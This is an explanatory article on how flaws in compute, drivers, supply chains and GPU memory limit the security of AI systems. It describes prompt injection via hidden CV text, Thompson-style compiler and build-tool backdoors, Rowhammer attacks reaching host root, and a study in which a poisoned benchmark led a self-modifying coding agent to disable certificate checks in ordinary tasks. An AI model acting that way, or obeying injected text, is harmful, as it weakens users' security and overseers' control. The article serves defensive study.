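# How the Security of Compute, Data and Software Limits the Security of AI Systems

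## The layers an AI system runs on

An AI application, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, is mostly ordinary software with a model inside it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Other programs have to load this file onto specialised chips, feed it text and return the output to whoever requested it. The *stack* is all the hardware, software, model files and data that the application needs to run. A *layer* is one level of the stack. Each layer relies on the layers below it and serves the layers above.

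There is no agreed list of layers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists five: hardware; compute infrastructure; an "AI core" of data, algorithms and models; deployment; and integration with users and other software. Most organisations depend on outside suppliers for much of this. In the workshop behind the white paper, 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, but only 18 people filled in the survey.

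Security specialists usually divide what they protect into three properties. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry with wording from the US standards agency NIST, defines *confidentiality* as preserving authorised restrictions on who sees information, *integrity* as guarding against improper changes or destruction, and *availability* as timely and reliable access. A chatbot fails on confidentiality if it shows one employee another's salary, on integrity if it quotes a doctored leave policy, and on availability if it is down. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit to cause such a failure. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers procedures and internal controls as well as code, so a sloppy approval process can be a vulnerability too.

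NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, on the ground, in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that the security of AI systems is "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure underneath. (Since October 2026 the project's title has been NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order told federal agencies to replace the words "Artificial Intelligence".)

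### One question, from the keyboard to the chip

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot, which searches internal documents, how much parental leave she gets after two years.

The first program to handle her question is the application, which the company usually runs itself. The company's engineers have already split its documents into passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and built a searchable index of those lists. The application converts the question in the same way, fetches the closest passages, and combines them with the question and some standing instructions into one text, called the *prompt*. The application can therefore read the question, the passages and the eventual answer, and change any of them before passing them on.

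An application's privileges determine how many documents it can open. NIST's entry for *privilege* defines it as a right that permits access to something otherwise restricted. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. If the application logs in to the document store with a credential that opens every file, including salary letters, only the application's code prevents an employee using it from reading them.

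The prompt goes next to an *AI gateway*, software that sits between applications and model providers and holds the keys to those providers. The company often runs this too. With a gateway, fifty internal applications don't each need their own copy of a provider's key, but the gateway can read all their prompts and answers. It can also select which model answers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how routing rules in the serving software can send traffic to a different version of a model without changing the model files.

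At this layer, the user's question usually leaves the company and goes to an outside model provider. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes two servers where the provider has to handle the user's text in readable form. One is the API server, which converts the prompt into *tokens*, the fragments of text that models work on, and runs most of the logic around a request. The other is the inference server, which runs the model to generate the answer token by token and is the only one of the two that needs the model's weights.

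The question crosses the internet in encrypted form but must be decrypted before the model can process it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model means repeatedly multiplying the inputs by the weights, which requires direct access to both sets of values. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they were not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. Whoever controls the inference server can therefore ordinarily read prompts, copy the weights and alter answers. A company that serves an open model on its own machines has the same steps to secure, but runs more of them itself.

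The inference server typically runs in a *container*, a package that bundles a program with the libraries it needs and separates it from other programs on the machine. This separation is a form of *isolation*, which stops one program, user or machine from reading or changing another's data. The machine's administrator can normally still read the memory of every container on it. Engineers build the container from a base image that someone else, often NVIDIA, publishes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when NVIDIA patches such an image, the training jobs and serving systems built on it change together.

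On a rented machine, the cloud company usually also runs a *hypervisor*, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

Below the container is the *driver*, the software the operating system uses to control the chip. The chip's manufacturer writes it, and whoever manages the machine installs it. Drivers run with the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which on a normal machine can access all of the memory. Even without an attacker, a driver update can shift the model's outputs by changing how the chip performs floating-point calculations.

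The next layer is the accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once. It is physically separate from the main processor and has its own memory, so the prompt and the weights must both be transferred to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify this transfer as the main difficulty in protecting a model on an accelerator. Their second concern is that someone could bypass the protection through the chip's debugging and measurement features, such as memory dumps and performance counters. A cloud company or the model provider usually owns the chip, and the manufacturer supplies its *firmware*, the low-level software that runs on the device.

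The answer returns by the same route, and a filter may block or rewrite it before the application shows it to the employee. Logs commonly keep copies of requests, outputs and retrieved passages, which teams reuse for evaluation and further training. A monitoring service that had no part in answering the question may therefore be able to read it.

### Who has to behave correctly

NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that enforces a security policy. In practice, it is the set of components that must all behave correctly for a given security property to hold, so the set depends on the property. If the property is that nobody unauthorised reads the employee's question, the set includes the application, the gateway, both of the provider's servers, the host's kernel,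 the hypervisor, the driver, the firmware and the logs.

Engineers can make the set smaller. In the design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the machine passes *attestation*, a check of signed evidence about what hardware and software is running. The host can then run the service without being able to read the model or the requests. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the main processor needs a protected area as well as the GPU, because the program that launches the GPU's work runs on the main processor and also handles the readable text and the weights.

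Anthropic has explored a related approach in which a small "loader" decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator, while most of the inference server has no access to readable data. Engineers could then change the rest of the server often without risking confidentiality. Anthropic presented the design as an early research sketch, and it still relies on cloud companies for the hypervisor and the physical data centre. Such systems are exceptions to the trace above, but they mostly shift trust to other places rather than remove the need for it.

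Contracts divide the stack differently. Microsoft takes responsibility for securing the AI infrastructure, model hosting and platform-level safeguards, while its customers are responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* in May 2026. The framework has five layers, and CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* says it assigns exactly one responsible party to each component. This helps when something breaks and several companies dispute who is responsible, but customers still depend on components they don't maintain. For example, a customer can lose data through a driver that another party has the duty to maintain.

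### Where the model came from

The discussion so far has not covered where the model file came from. Most of its history took place at other organisations.

The first layer is data collection. Developers gather text from web crawls, commercial feeds and internal systems, and run it through software that routes, cleans and deduplicates it. The operators of the original sources can change what they publish without telling anyone. Whoever runs the collection software can also change the dataset, sometimes by accident. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an edit to a routing rule or a retry policy can alter what ends up in a training set, even if the sources and the training code stay the same. For some kinds of training, people or automated systems also label or rank the data, which lets them influence what the model learns.

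Training turns the data into weights. Few organisations train large models from scratch, because it costs so much. Many others *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Both run on the same kind of stack as the chatbot, with containers, drivers and accelerators. In both, the training program can read all the data and write every weight.

The result is a model file, which engineers can't review the way they review a script, because nobody can learn how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights. This is part of the reason Cesarano and Monperrus count verifiability among four structural gaps in the AI supply chain.

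Developers then upload the file to a *registry*, a service that stores and distributes versions of models. Hugging Face Hub is the main public registry for open models, and many companies run private ones. A registry's operator can replace a file, and so can anyone with the credential to publish under that model's name. Systems that automatically update to the latest version will download the replacement.

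### Counting the code

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology published a measurement of how much software a full AI stack contains. They listed the jobs the stack needs done, such as organising training runs, storing vectors and keeping a model registry, and a language model proposed open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and they made sure that every job had at least one project. The final list had 48 projects, each fixed at a released version.

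A *dependency* is a package that other software needs, and a *transitive* dependency is one that another dependency pulls in. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. The researchers used standard package managers to follow each chain of dependencies to its end and found 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, roughly 392 million in all. For each line in a deliberately chosen project, dependencies add nearly four more. Shared infrastructure (containers, build systems, monitoring), which serves data collection, training and inference, accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines.

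No real request runs all 392 million lines of code. The total includes training software that a company renting a model through an API would never install, and a program may use only one function from a large package. The researchers did not measure how much of the code ever runs, how much of it an attacker could reach, or how many vulnerabilities it has. They call their stack of 48 projects representative, but a different selection would give a different total.

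The count is too low in other respects. For components in C and C++, the researchers recorded only direct dependencies. Their dependency graph also leaves out links that appear only at run time, including links to the most privileged layers, such as a program's reliance on a GPU driver or its calls to the Linux kernel.

Whether code is reachable matters a great deal for an accidental flaw, because an attacker has to get input to it. It matters much less for a deliberately poisoned package, because malicious code can often run as soon as a machine installs or loads the package. The KTH figures are best taken as a measure of how many strangers' work an operator accepts, and are nearly useless as an estimate of danger.

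### Attacks that need no fault in the stack

Even if every one of those lines were perfect, someone could still attack the chatbot by getting a document into its index that contains a hidden sentence addressed to the model.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system processes. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which a job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a web form's input runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases treat commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps them apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts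 the next token from a sequence of tokens. Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking some of the text as data or by training the model to give their own instructions priority, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop it completely.

In a prompt injection attack, the container, driver and model weights are all intact, and the stack delivers the hostile text to the model as designed. When the stack itself is at fault, an intruder who controls the inference server doesn't need clever wording, and even a model with flawless judgement would be no defence. An operator can patch a driver, but for prompt injection David C advises limiting what the system can do. The worst outcome is roughly what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, so they can do much less harm through a chatbot that can only look up leave policies than through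 one that can also open salary letters and send email. In both kinds of attack, the damage depends on the system's privileges, which are part of the stack.

Some attacks straddle the line. Somebody who tampers with training data uses a weakness in the data pipeline to change how the model behaves.

Developers seem to report more security problems with software and infrastructure than with models and data. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security-related discussions from Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub, then labelled the issues in a sample of 753. Software, infrastructure, dependencies and outside services account for 1,284 of the labels (about 84%), and models and data for 241 (about 16%). The first group is somewhat inflated because the study counts accidental failures as security issues, and 325 of the group's labels concern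 incompatibilities that make programs crash or misbehave. Without those, the share is still 80%. A more serious limitation is that the sample may underrepresent problems with models, since people go to these sites to report broken software and a user misled by a chatbot may never write a bug report.

The same sample shows a gap in solutions. Nguyen and colleagues found 201 labels for dependency problems and 192 for solutions involving dependencies and the supply chain. They found 164 labels for problems with model inputs and outputs, but 33 for the main solutions to them, better prompts and content filters.

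## Why a fault in a lower layer limits the layers above it

Suppose the company with the parental-leave chatbot adds a filter that blocks any answer containing a salary. The filter is a program in the server's memory that reads its list of forbidden patterns from a file and relies on the operating system to pass it each answer. Somebody who controls the operating system can rewrite the filter, empty the list or route answers around the filter, all without finding a flaw in it.

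A protection is itself code and data, which a lower layer stores and runs. Whoever controls that layer can alter or bypass the protection, so its guarantee holds only if that layer is secure. That layer usually depends on another one, so the same reasoning applies at each layer down to the chip.

Some faults don't give anyone control. A driver bug that only crashes the machine makes the chatbot unavailable, but it doesn't let anyone edit the filter. The argument also covers only what follows if a lower layer fails, not how often that happens. Its first premise is hard to dispute, but the second has exceptions.

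### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known demonstration in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). It concerns a *compiler*, a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into a *binary*, which computers run. The Unix compiler for the C language was written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version.

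Thompson began with an old student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra code and will print that too.

He then showed that a fact can survive in a compiler's binary after it is deleted from the source. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. The installed compiler now translates `\v` as 11, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. Every later compiler inherits the number from the one that built it, and nobody will find it by reading the source.

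In the last step, the attack itself, Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix `login` program and made the compiled version also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the compiler's own source and used the self-copying trick to insert both pieces into the new binary. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source.

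After that, the source code of both the compiler and `login` was clean. But anyone who rebuilt the compiler with the installed binary got another compromised compiler, which put the backdoor into `login` again.

*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on the programming blog research!rsc, describes running the original code, obtained from Thompson, in an emulator. The code is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and dates from 1975 at the latest. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compromised compiler. A bug made the compiler grow as it repeatedly compiled itself, and the group noticed. They eventually broke the self-copying, but according to Thompson, they never learned what they had broken.

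Thompson credited the idea to an earlier Air Force document that he could no longer trace. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) identified it as their own 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an operating system that influenced Unix. During that evaluation, they planted a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT and confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then delivered it to a computer in the Pentagon. Their report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication.

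In Thompson's example, the compiler need not be on the machine that it compromises. It may have compiled the software years earlier, on someone else's computer. The trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for the system to be secure, therefore includes the tools that built the software and the tools that built those tools.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base as small compared with the rest of the system. Since the 1970s, designers of secure operating systems have wanted the mechanism that enforces access rules to be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse fully. The first two requirements correspond to the two routes in the argument's second premise. The third has become harder to meet. The core of Multics was about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which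 people then considered very large. Karger and Schell cite an estimate of 1,767 kilobytes for one Linux security module with its example policy, excluding the Linux kernel itself.

### The arithmetic of many components

Suppose a security property needs all *n* components to hold, and component *i* fails in a given year with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. If the failures are independent, the chance that everything holds is the product

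$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The AI stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured has 48 open-source projects. They did not estimate failure rates, but if each project independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 38% (1 − 0.99^48). If a failure in any of the 11,508 packages behind those projects also counted, a yearly failure rate of about one in 24,000 per package would be enough to produce the same 38%.

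Independence is a poor assumption for software that shares maintainers, base images and credentials. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere from the largest single *p<sub>i</sub>* to the sum of them all, capped at 1. For 48 components, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, it is 1% if all 48 always fail together, for instance because one stolen credential opens every project, and 48% if no two ever fail in the same year.

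The average number of failures is 0.48 a year in every case, so the low end doesn't represent fewer failures overall. If failures always come together, the operator has, on average, 99 years with no failures for every year in which everything fails at once.

These figures also hold only if each component affects the property in question. A broken monitoring dashboard, for example, may not affect who can read an employee's prompt, in which case its figure should be left out of the multiplication.

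The same formula sets a minimum for the risk to an application. Suppose the host machine has a 5% yearly chance of compromise, the application has its own 1% chance of failure, and the two are independent.

| Yearly failure rate of the application | Yearly chance of host compromise | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 5.1% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 1.5% |

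A tenfold improvement in the application removes less than one percentage point of risk, and even a perfect application leaves a 5% risk. The same improvement in the host removes about four and a half points, but the application's developers may well be unable to make it because another company runs the host.

### Why "weakest link" misleads

A system can be less secure than its weakest link, so the common saying that it is as secure as its weakest link is too optimistic. In the example of 48 independent components, each component has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails, and the system with it, is 38%.

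The slogan also leaves out what happens after a link breaks. A component's *blast radius* is everything an attacker can reach by compromising it. For example, a chatbot with a 10% yearly chance of compromise might be able to open 1,000 harmless documents, while a storage server with a 1% chance holds a million confidential ones. The chatbot is the weaker link, but its expected loss is 100 documents a year and the server's is 10,000. An operator who always repaired the weakest component first would wrongly start with the chatbot.

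Build tools that seem equally routine can differ widely in how many programs they affect, as an experiment by Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) shows. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, they carried out a version of Thompson's attack without modifying a compiler. They instead used `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. A compiler affects only programs written in the languages it compiles, whereas `strip` processes finished programs written in any language.

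The researchers targeted NixOS, a complete operating system whose maintainers build its packages from source. The build needs some existing programs to begin, so it starts from a *bootstrap seed* of roughly twenty ready-made ones. The researchers replaced one of these, `strip`, with a tampered copy and changed none of the source code or build instructions. When the build produced a new `strip` from clean source, the tampered copy processed it and inserted the payload. The new copy then inserted the payload into the next copy of `strip` and into the other programs it processed.

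The researchers built a full graphical installer this way, with a payload that only printed a message. Of the 3,791 programs a user could start from the command line, all but Firefox printed the message. Firefox was the exception because its build instructions switch `strip` off. Every package still built, and none of the operating system's functional tests failed.

Malka and colleagues then examined nearly forty utilities used in the same build. Only `strip` and `patchelf` clearly met the conditions for spreading the payload, though two file-copying tools were plausible carriers. Others, such as `make` and `tar`, don't normally rewrite finished programs, so they wouldn't spread the payload this way. A tampered `make` could presumably do harm in other ways, since it runs the build's commands.

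The experiment assumes that an attacker has already placed a file in the seed, so it measures how far the attack can spread but not how likely it is to happen. Its details are also specific to NixOS, since other distributions may not run `strip` by default. Still, one file of the twenty was enough to reach nearly everything, and a review of its source code would not have revealed the attack.

### Where the argument fails

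The second premise, that whoever controls a lower layer can alter or bypass the protections above it, does not always hold. Cryptography can prevent this when the lower layer only carries or stores data.

The reasoning goes back to an accidental fault in a network at MIT. The network checked data on each hop between *gateways*, the computers that joined its parts, but not while the data was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping two bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers had assumed the network was reliable, and the fault corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to correct them by hand by comparing them with old listings.

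Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, use the example of a file transfer to argue for checking the file at the two ends. The receiving computer reads the saved file back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to the sending computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If they differ, the sender tries again. The network can then be faulty without the file ending up wrong, though a very bad network will slow the transfer.

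An attacker who changes a file can also recalculate a plain checksum, but can't forge a digital signature without the secret key. Lampson and colleagues point out that a signed message is as convincing from an untrusted source as from a trusted one, so neither the storage nor the channel belongs to the trusted computing base. Encryption can keep data secret in a similar way if the applications at each end hold the keys. If the network encrypts the data instead, users must trust it with the keys, and the data is readable on the destination machine before it reaches the application.

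An untrusted store can still withhold data. Lampson and colleagues therefore ask for systems that are "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted component breaks, the system may wrongly deny access but won't wrongly grant it. This protects confidentiality and integrity but can reduce availability.

For AI, the larger limitation is that the inference server needs the prompt in readable form, so encryption in transit doesn't protect the prompt from whoever controls that server. Signature checks also depend on the security of the receiving computer, because an attacker who controls it can make the check report success for any file.

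*Isolation* partly addresses this by removing components from the trusted base. An application's security ordinarily depends on the operating system under it. *A Trusted Open Platform*, by England, Lampson and colleagues, describes a Microsoft design that adds mechanisms to a personal computer so that selected software can protect itself from the operating system, the device drivers and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. A compromised driver then no longer implies a compromised application, but the application now depends on the mechanism that enforces the barrier. This improves security if the mechanism is smaller and harder to attack than what it replaces. Hardware attestation can give outsiders evidence that the mechanism is in place.

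Redundancy helps when the copies can fail separately. Recompiling a suspect compiler from its source is useless against Thompson's attack if the suspect compiler does the recompiling. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way round this that uses a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting binary should behave like the suspect one, though its bytes will usually differ.
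2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new binary with the suspect one, bit for bit.

If the two binaries match, the suspect binary corresponds to its source. The second compiler can be slow, and it doesn't have to be perfectly clean, because a backdoor would escape the comparison only if it affected both sides in the same way. That is unlikely if the two compilers are independent. The method requires builds to be reproducible, so that the same inputs always give the same output. This is harder than it sounds, because compilers often embed details such as file names and the current time.

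Malka and colleagues found that this defence fails if both builds pass through the same tampered `strip`, because both outputs then contain the same payload and comparing them reveals no difference. Independent rebuilds of a whole package also miss tampering in the seed if everyone begins from the same one.

Two independent checks that each fail 2% of the time will both fail only 0.04% of the time. If both run on one host with a 5% chance of compromise, the chance that both fail rises to just over 5%, because an attacker who takes over the host defeats both checks. A third check on that host would barely lower that risk. Shrinking the part that the checks share works better. Malka and colleagues cite GNU Guix, another software distribution, whose developers cut its binary seed to a few hundred bytes and build everything else from source that people can audit.

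For the same reason, a monitor needs to be independent of the machine it monitors. Karger and Schell erased the traces of their intrusion into Multics, and they warn that an attacker who subverts an operating system can make it selectively bypass an intrusion detector running on top. They had also rehearsed on a duplicate machine, so a detector would have had only one isolated anomaly to detect. A monitor on separate hardware, with logs that the monitored machine can't rewrite, is much harder to bypass and can shorten an intrusion, though it won't prevent one.

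### The objection from AI-specific attacks

Some attacks on AI systems work even when the stack is intact. Prompt injection is one example, and another closely resembles Thompson's attack. A critic could accept everything so far and still argue that perhaps these attacks, rather than faults in lower layers, deserve the attention.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) attacked coding agents that rewrite themselves. These agents attempt a *benchmark*, a set of test tasks, and then modify their own instructions or tools to do better. The attacker controlled only the benchmark, not the agent's starting code or the model inside it.

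The most successful benchmark asked the agents to write programs that fetch web pages. Such programs normally check a site's certificate, which confirms that they have reached the right site and not an impostor. Every test server presented an untrusted certificate, so the only way to pass was to switch the check off. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, an agent called Hyperagents wrote itself instructions that led it to switch the check off in ordinary tasks too, where this was unnecessary. Contamination often persisted after further rounds of self-improvement on clean benchmarks.

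The attack is less dependable than Thompson's. On another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, it worked only after the researchers changed an internal prompt, which a real attacker could not have done. Several other planted weaknesses did not look promising enough for a full trial. But where the attack did work, patched drivers and properly signed packages would not have stopped it, and a signature on the benchmark would have confirmed only who published it.

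A secure stack is necessary but not sufficient for a guarantee about an AI system. Plexal and GCSCC call securing the AI supply chain foundational to resilience, and in the same announcement list data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the vulnerabilities unique to AI. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the usual software integrity checks don't transfer well to models. Developers can't reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching checksum shows that a file is unchanged but not that the claimed training process produced it.

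The dependence argument can't show whether securing the model or securing the stack deserves more money, because that depends on how likely each kind of attack is to succeed. Suppose a system faces a 20% yearly chance of a successful AI-specific attack and a 5% chance of a successful attack on its stack. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 24%. A perfect stack would still leave 20%, so the critic would be right to start with the model and what it is allowed to do. Once that work had cut the 20% to 1%, the combined risk would be 5.95%, nearly all of it from the stack.

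## Accelerators, memory and firmware

While a company's chatbot answers a question about parental leave, the prompt and the model's weights are in the accelerator's memory in readable form. If the operator shares the accelerator among several customers, their programs use the same memory chips. Every layer above the accelerator relies on it to keep those programs apart.

### How a GPU separates its users

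Operators share GPUs because the cards are expensive and a single program often leaves a card partly idle. In *time-slicing*, programs take turns on the whole card, and each program's data can stay in memory while the others run. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU lets an operator split some server cards into partitions with separate memory channels. An operator can also give each customer a whole card.

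When programs share memory chips, the barrier between them is mostly *page tables*. Programs use only virtual memory addresses, which hardware on the GPU translates into physical ones through a table that the driver sets up. On an NVIDIA card, each process has its own tables (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). Two programs can both use "page 5" and reach different memory, and neither can reach the other's because no entry in its own table leads there.

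Each entry holds a few flags and the number of a *frame*, which is a block of physical memory. One flag determines whether the frame is on the card or in the host computer's main memory. The scheme is sound as long as only the driver can change an entry.

### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

The memory on these cards stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. The charge leaks away, so GPU memory has to refresh every row about every 32 milliseconds or less. Reading anything in a row activates the whole row, and each activation disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program activates one row so many times between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips, even if the program has no permission to read or write that neighbouring row.

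Researchers described the Rowhammer effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect rows that are activated unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overwhelm them by activating decoy rows.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first bit flips of this kind on a standalone NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. A GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to fetch data from memory, so hammering from a single thread was too slow. The researchers ran many threads in parallel and reached nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period. The weakest bit flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row. They hammered four of the memory's *banks*, which are independent blocks of rows, and found eight flips in total.

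A single bit flip can ruin a model. The test models stored each weight as a 16-bit number made up of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and overwhelms the effect of the other weights.

The attacking program lined up the victim's weights with a weak bit by occupying the memory and then releasing the piece that contained the bit, which the memory manager allocated to the victim's program. Trying 50 such placements took about half an hour per model, and with the best of them, a single flip cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to 0.08%.

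The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Of the four flips the researchers tried on the models, two changed a bit in the weight's fraction and had almost no effect, and none of their flips could hit the critical bit of a 32-bit weight. An operator would also soon notice a model that is almost always wrong. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that the same kind of corruption can also reach the KV cache, where a language model's server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed.

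### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

NVIDIA's cards keep page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can alter the tables that separate one user's memory from another's. Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to frame 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the first digit flips, the entry points to frame 13 (1101), even if that frame belongs to another user. If frame 13 holds another part of the attacker's page table, the attacker's program can rewrite those entries to reach any frame on the card.

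The hard part of the attack is getting page tables into the right places. Lin and colleagues found that the driver first puts them far from users' data, but once that region is full, it takes the next region from the memory available to users. This let them place one table over a weak bit and a second where the altered entry would point. The card was again an A6000, with error correction off.

The researchers used this access to sabotage models without changing their weights. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which does matrix multiplication for many AI programs, contained 5,436 branch instructions, the points where a program chooses between two paths. They narrowed these to 25 candidates, tested each one, and found a single branch whose removal cut the accuracy of all five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the score expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. The models'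 running time changed by less than 7%. A checksum of the weights would not have detected the sabotage, and users ordinarily can't inspect the code on the card.

The researchers also took over the host computer. Operators can limit a device's access to main memory with an *IOMMU*, hardware that confines the GPU to buffers the driver has set aside for it. The researchers left the IOMMU on and worked inside those buffers. They altered a message that normally only the GPU's firmware writes. The driver didn't check the message's length field, so it copied too much data and overwrote some of its own pointers. From there the researchers obtained a *root* shell, which gives unrestricted control of the operating system. A root shell on the host is also outside every container on the machine, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a flaw in the container software.

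Two other teams announced related attacks in the same week of April 2026. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page table, while GeForge corrupts the directory above it. Both give the attacker access to the host's main memory, but only if the IOMMU is disabled, which is the default BIOS setting.

### When error correction fails

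All these attacks needed the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off, as it often is. On an A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company noted that the researchers had shown that ECC mitigated the problem. This was correct for the bit flips anyone could produce at the time.

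An error-correcting code stores extra bits, so that valid patterns differ from one another in several places. A very simple code of the relevant kind stores a 0 as 0000 and a 1 as 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000 when an attacker starts hammering:

| Flips | Pattern in memory | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores the nearest valid pattern, 0000 | Correct data |
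| Two | 0011 | Finds both valid patterns equally near and reports an error | No correction, but an alarm |
| Three | 0111 | "Restores" the nearest valid pattern, 1111 | Wrong data and no alarm |

In the last case, the correction flips the fourth bit. NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. The Toronto group inferred that it uses far fewer check bits, one byte for every 16 bytes of data, but three flips in one block can still look like a single error.

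Whether ECC holds therefore depends on how often several flips land in the same 16-byte block. If *n* flips fall at random among *m* blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, so two flips placed at random have about a one in 8.4 million chance of sharing a block. GPUHammer produced an average of two flips per bank. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced an average of 14,311 per bank on the same model of card, enough that about 12 pairs per bank would be expected to share a block by chance. They counted 53 such pairs in four banks, or about 13 per bank.

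They managed this mainly by activating the rows next to the victim more often than the decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks had activated both equally often. CPU attacks had long favoured the rows next to the victim, but a GPU merges many repeated requests into one, which cancels the extra activations. The researchers found a way to keep the requests separate. They also worked out that the memory's protective refresh probably runs only once in about 72 refresh intervals, not in every interval as earlier work had assumed. Together, these findings let them hammer the critical row 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer had.

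Four workstation cards, tested with ECC off for 24 hours on each of four memory banks, had between 72,768 bit flips per GB (on an RTX A4000) and 377,552 (on an RTX A5000). The best CPU attack cited for comparison reached about 550,000. Preparing and carrying out a takeover on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's hammering pattern.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Furthest reach | IOMMU during host takeover | ECC during attack |
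|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model weights | No host takeover | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Host computer | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Host computer | On | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Host computer | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Host computer | On | On |

The researchers then switched ECC on for the A6000 and hammered four banks again. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. With about one such error per hour of hammering and 18 minutes to recover from each, the machine would be out of service for roughly 23% of the day. Nine errors in one bank also make the card report itself as defective. The researchers reached that point in less than 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

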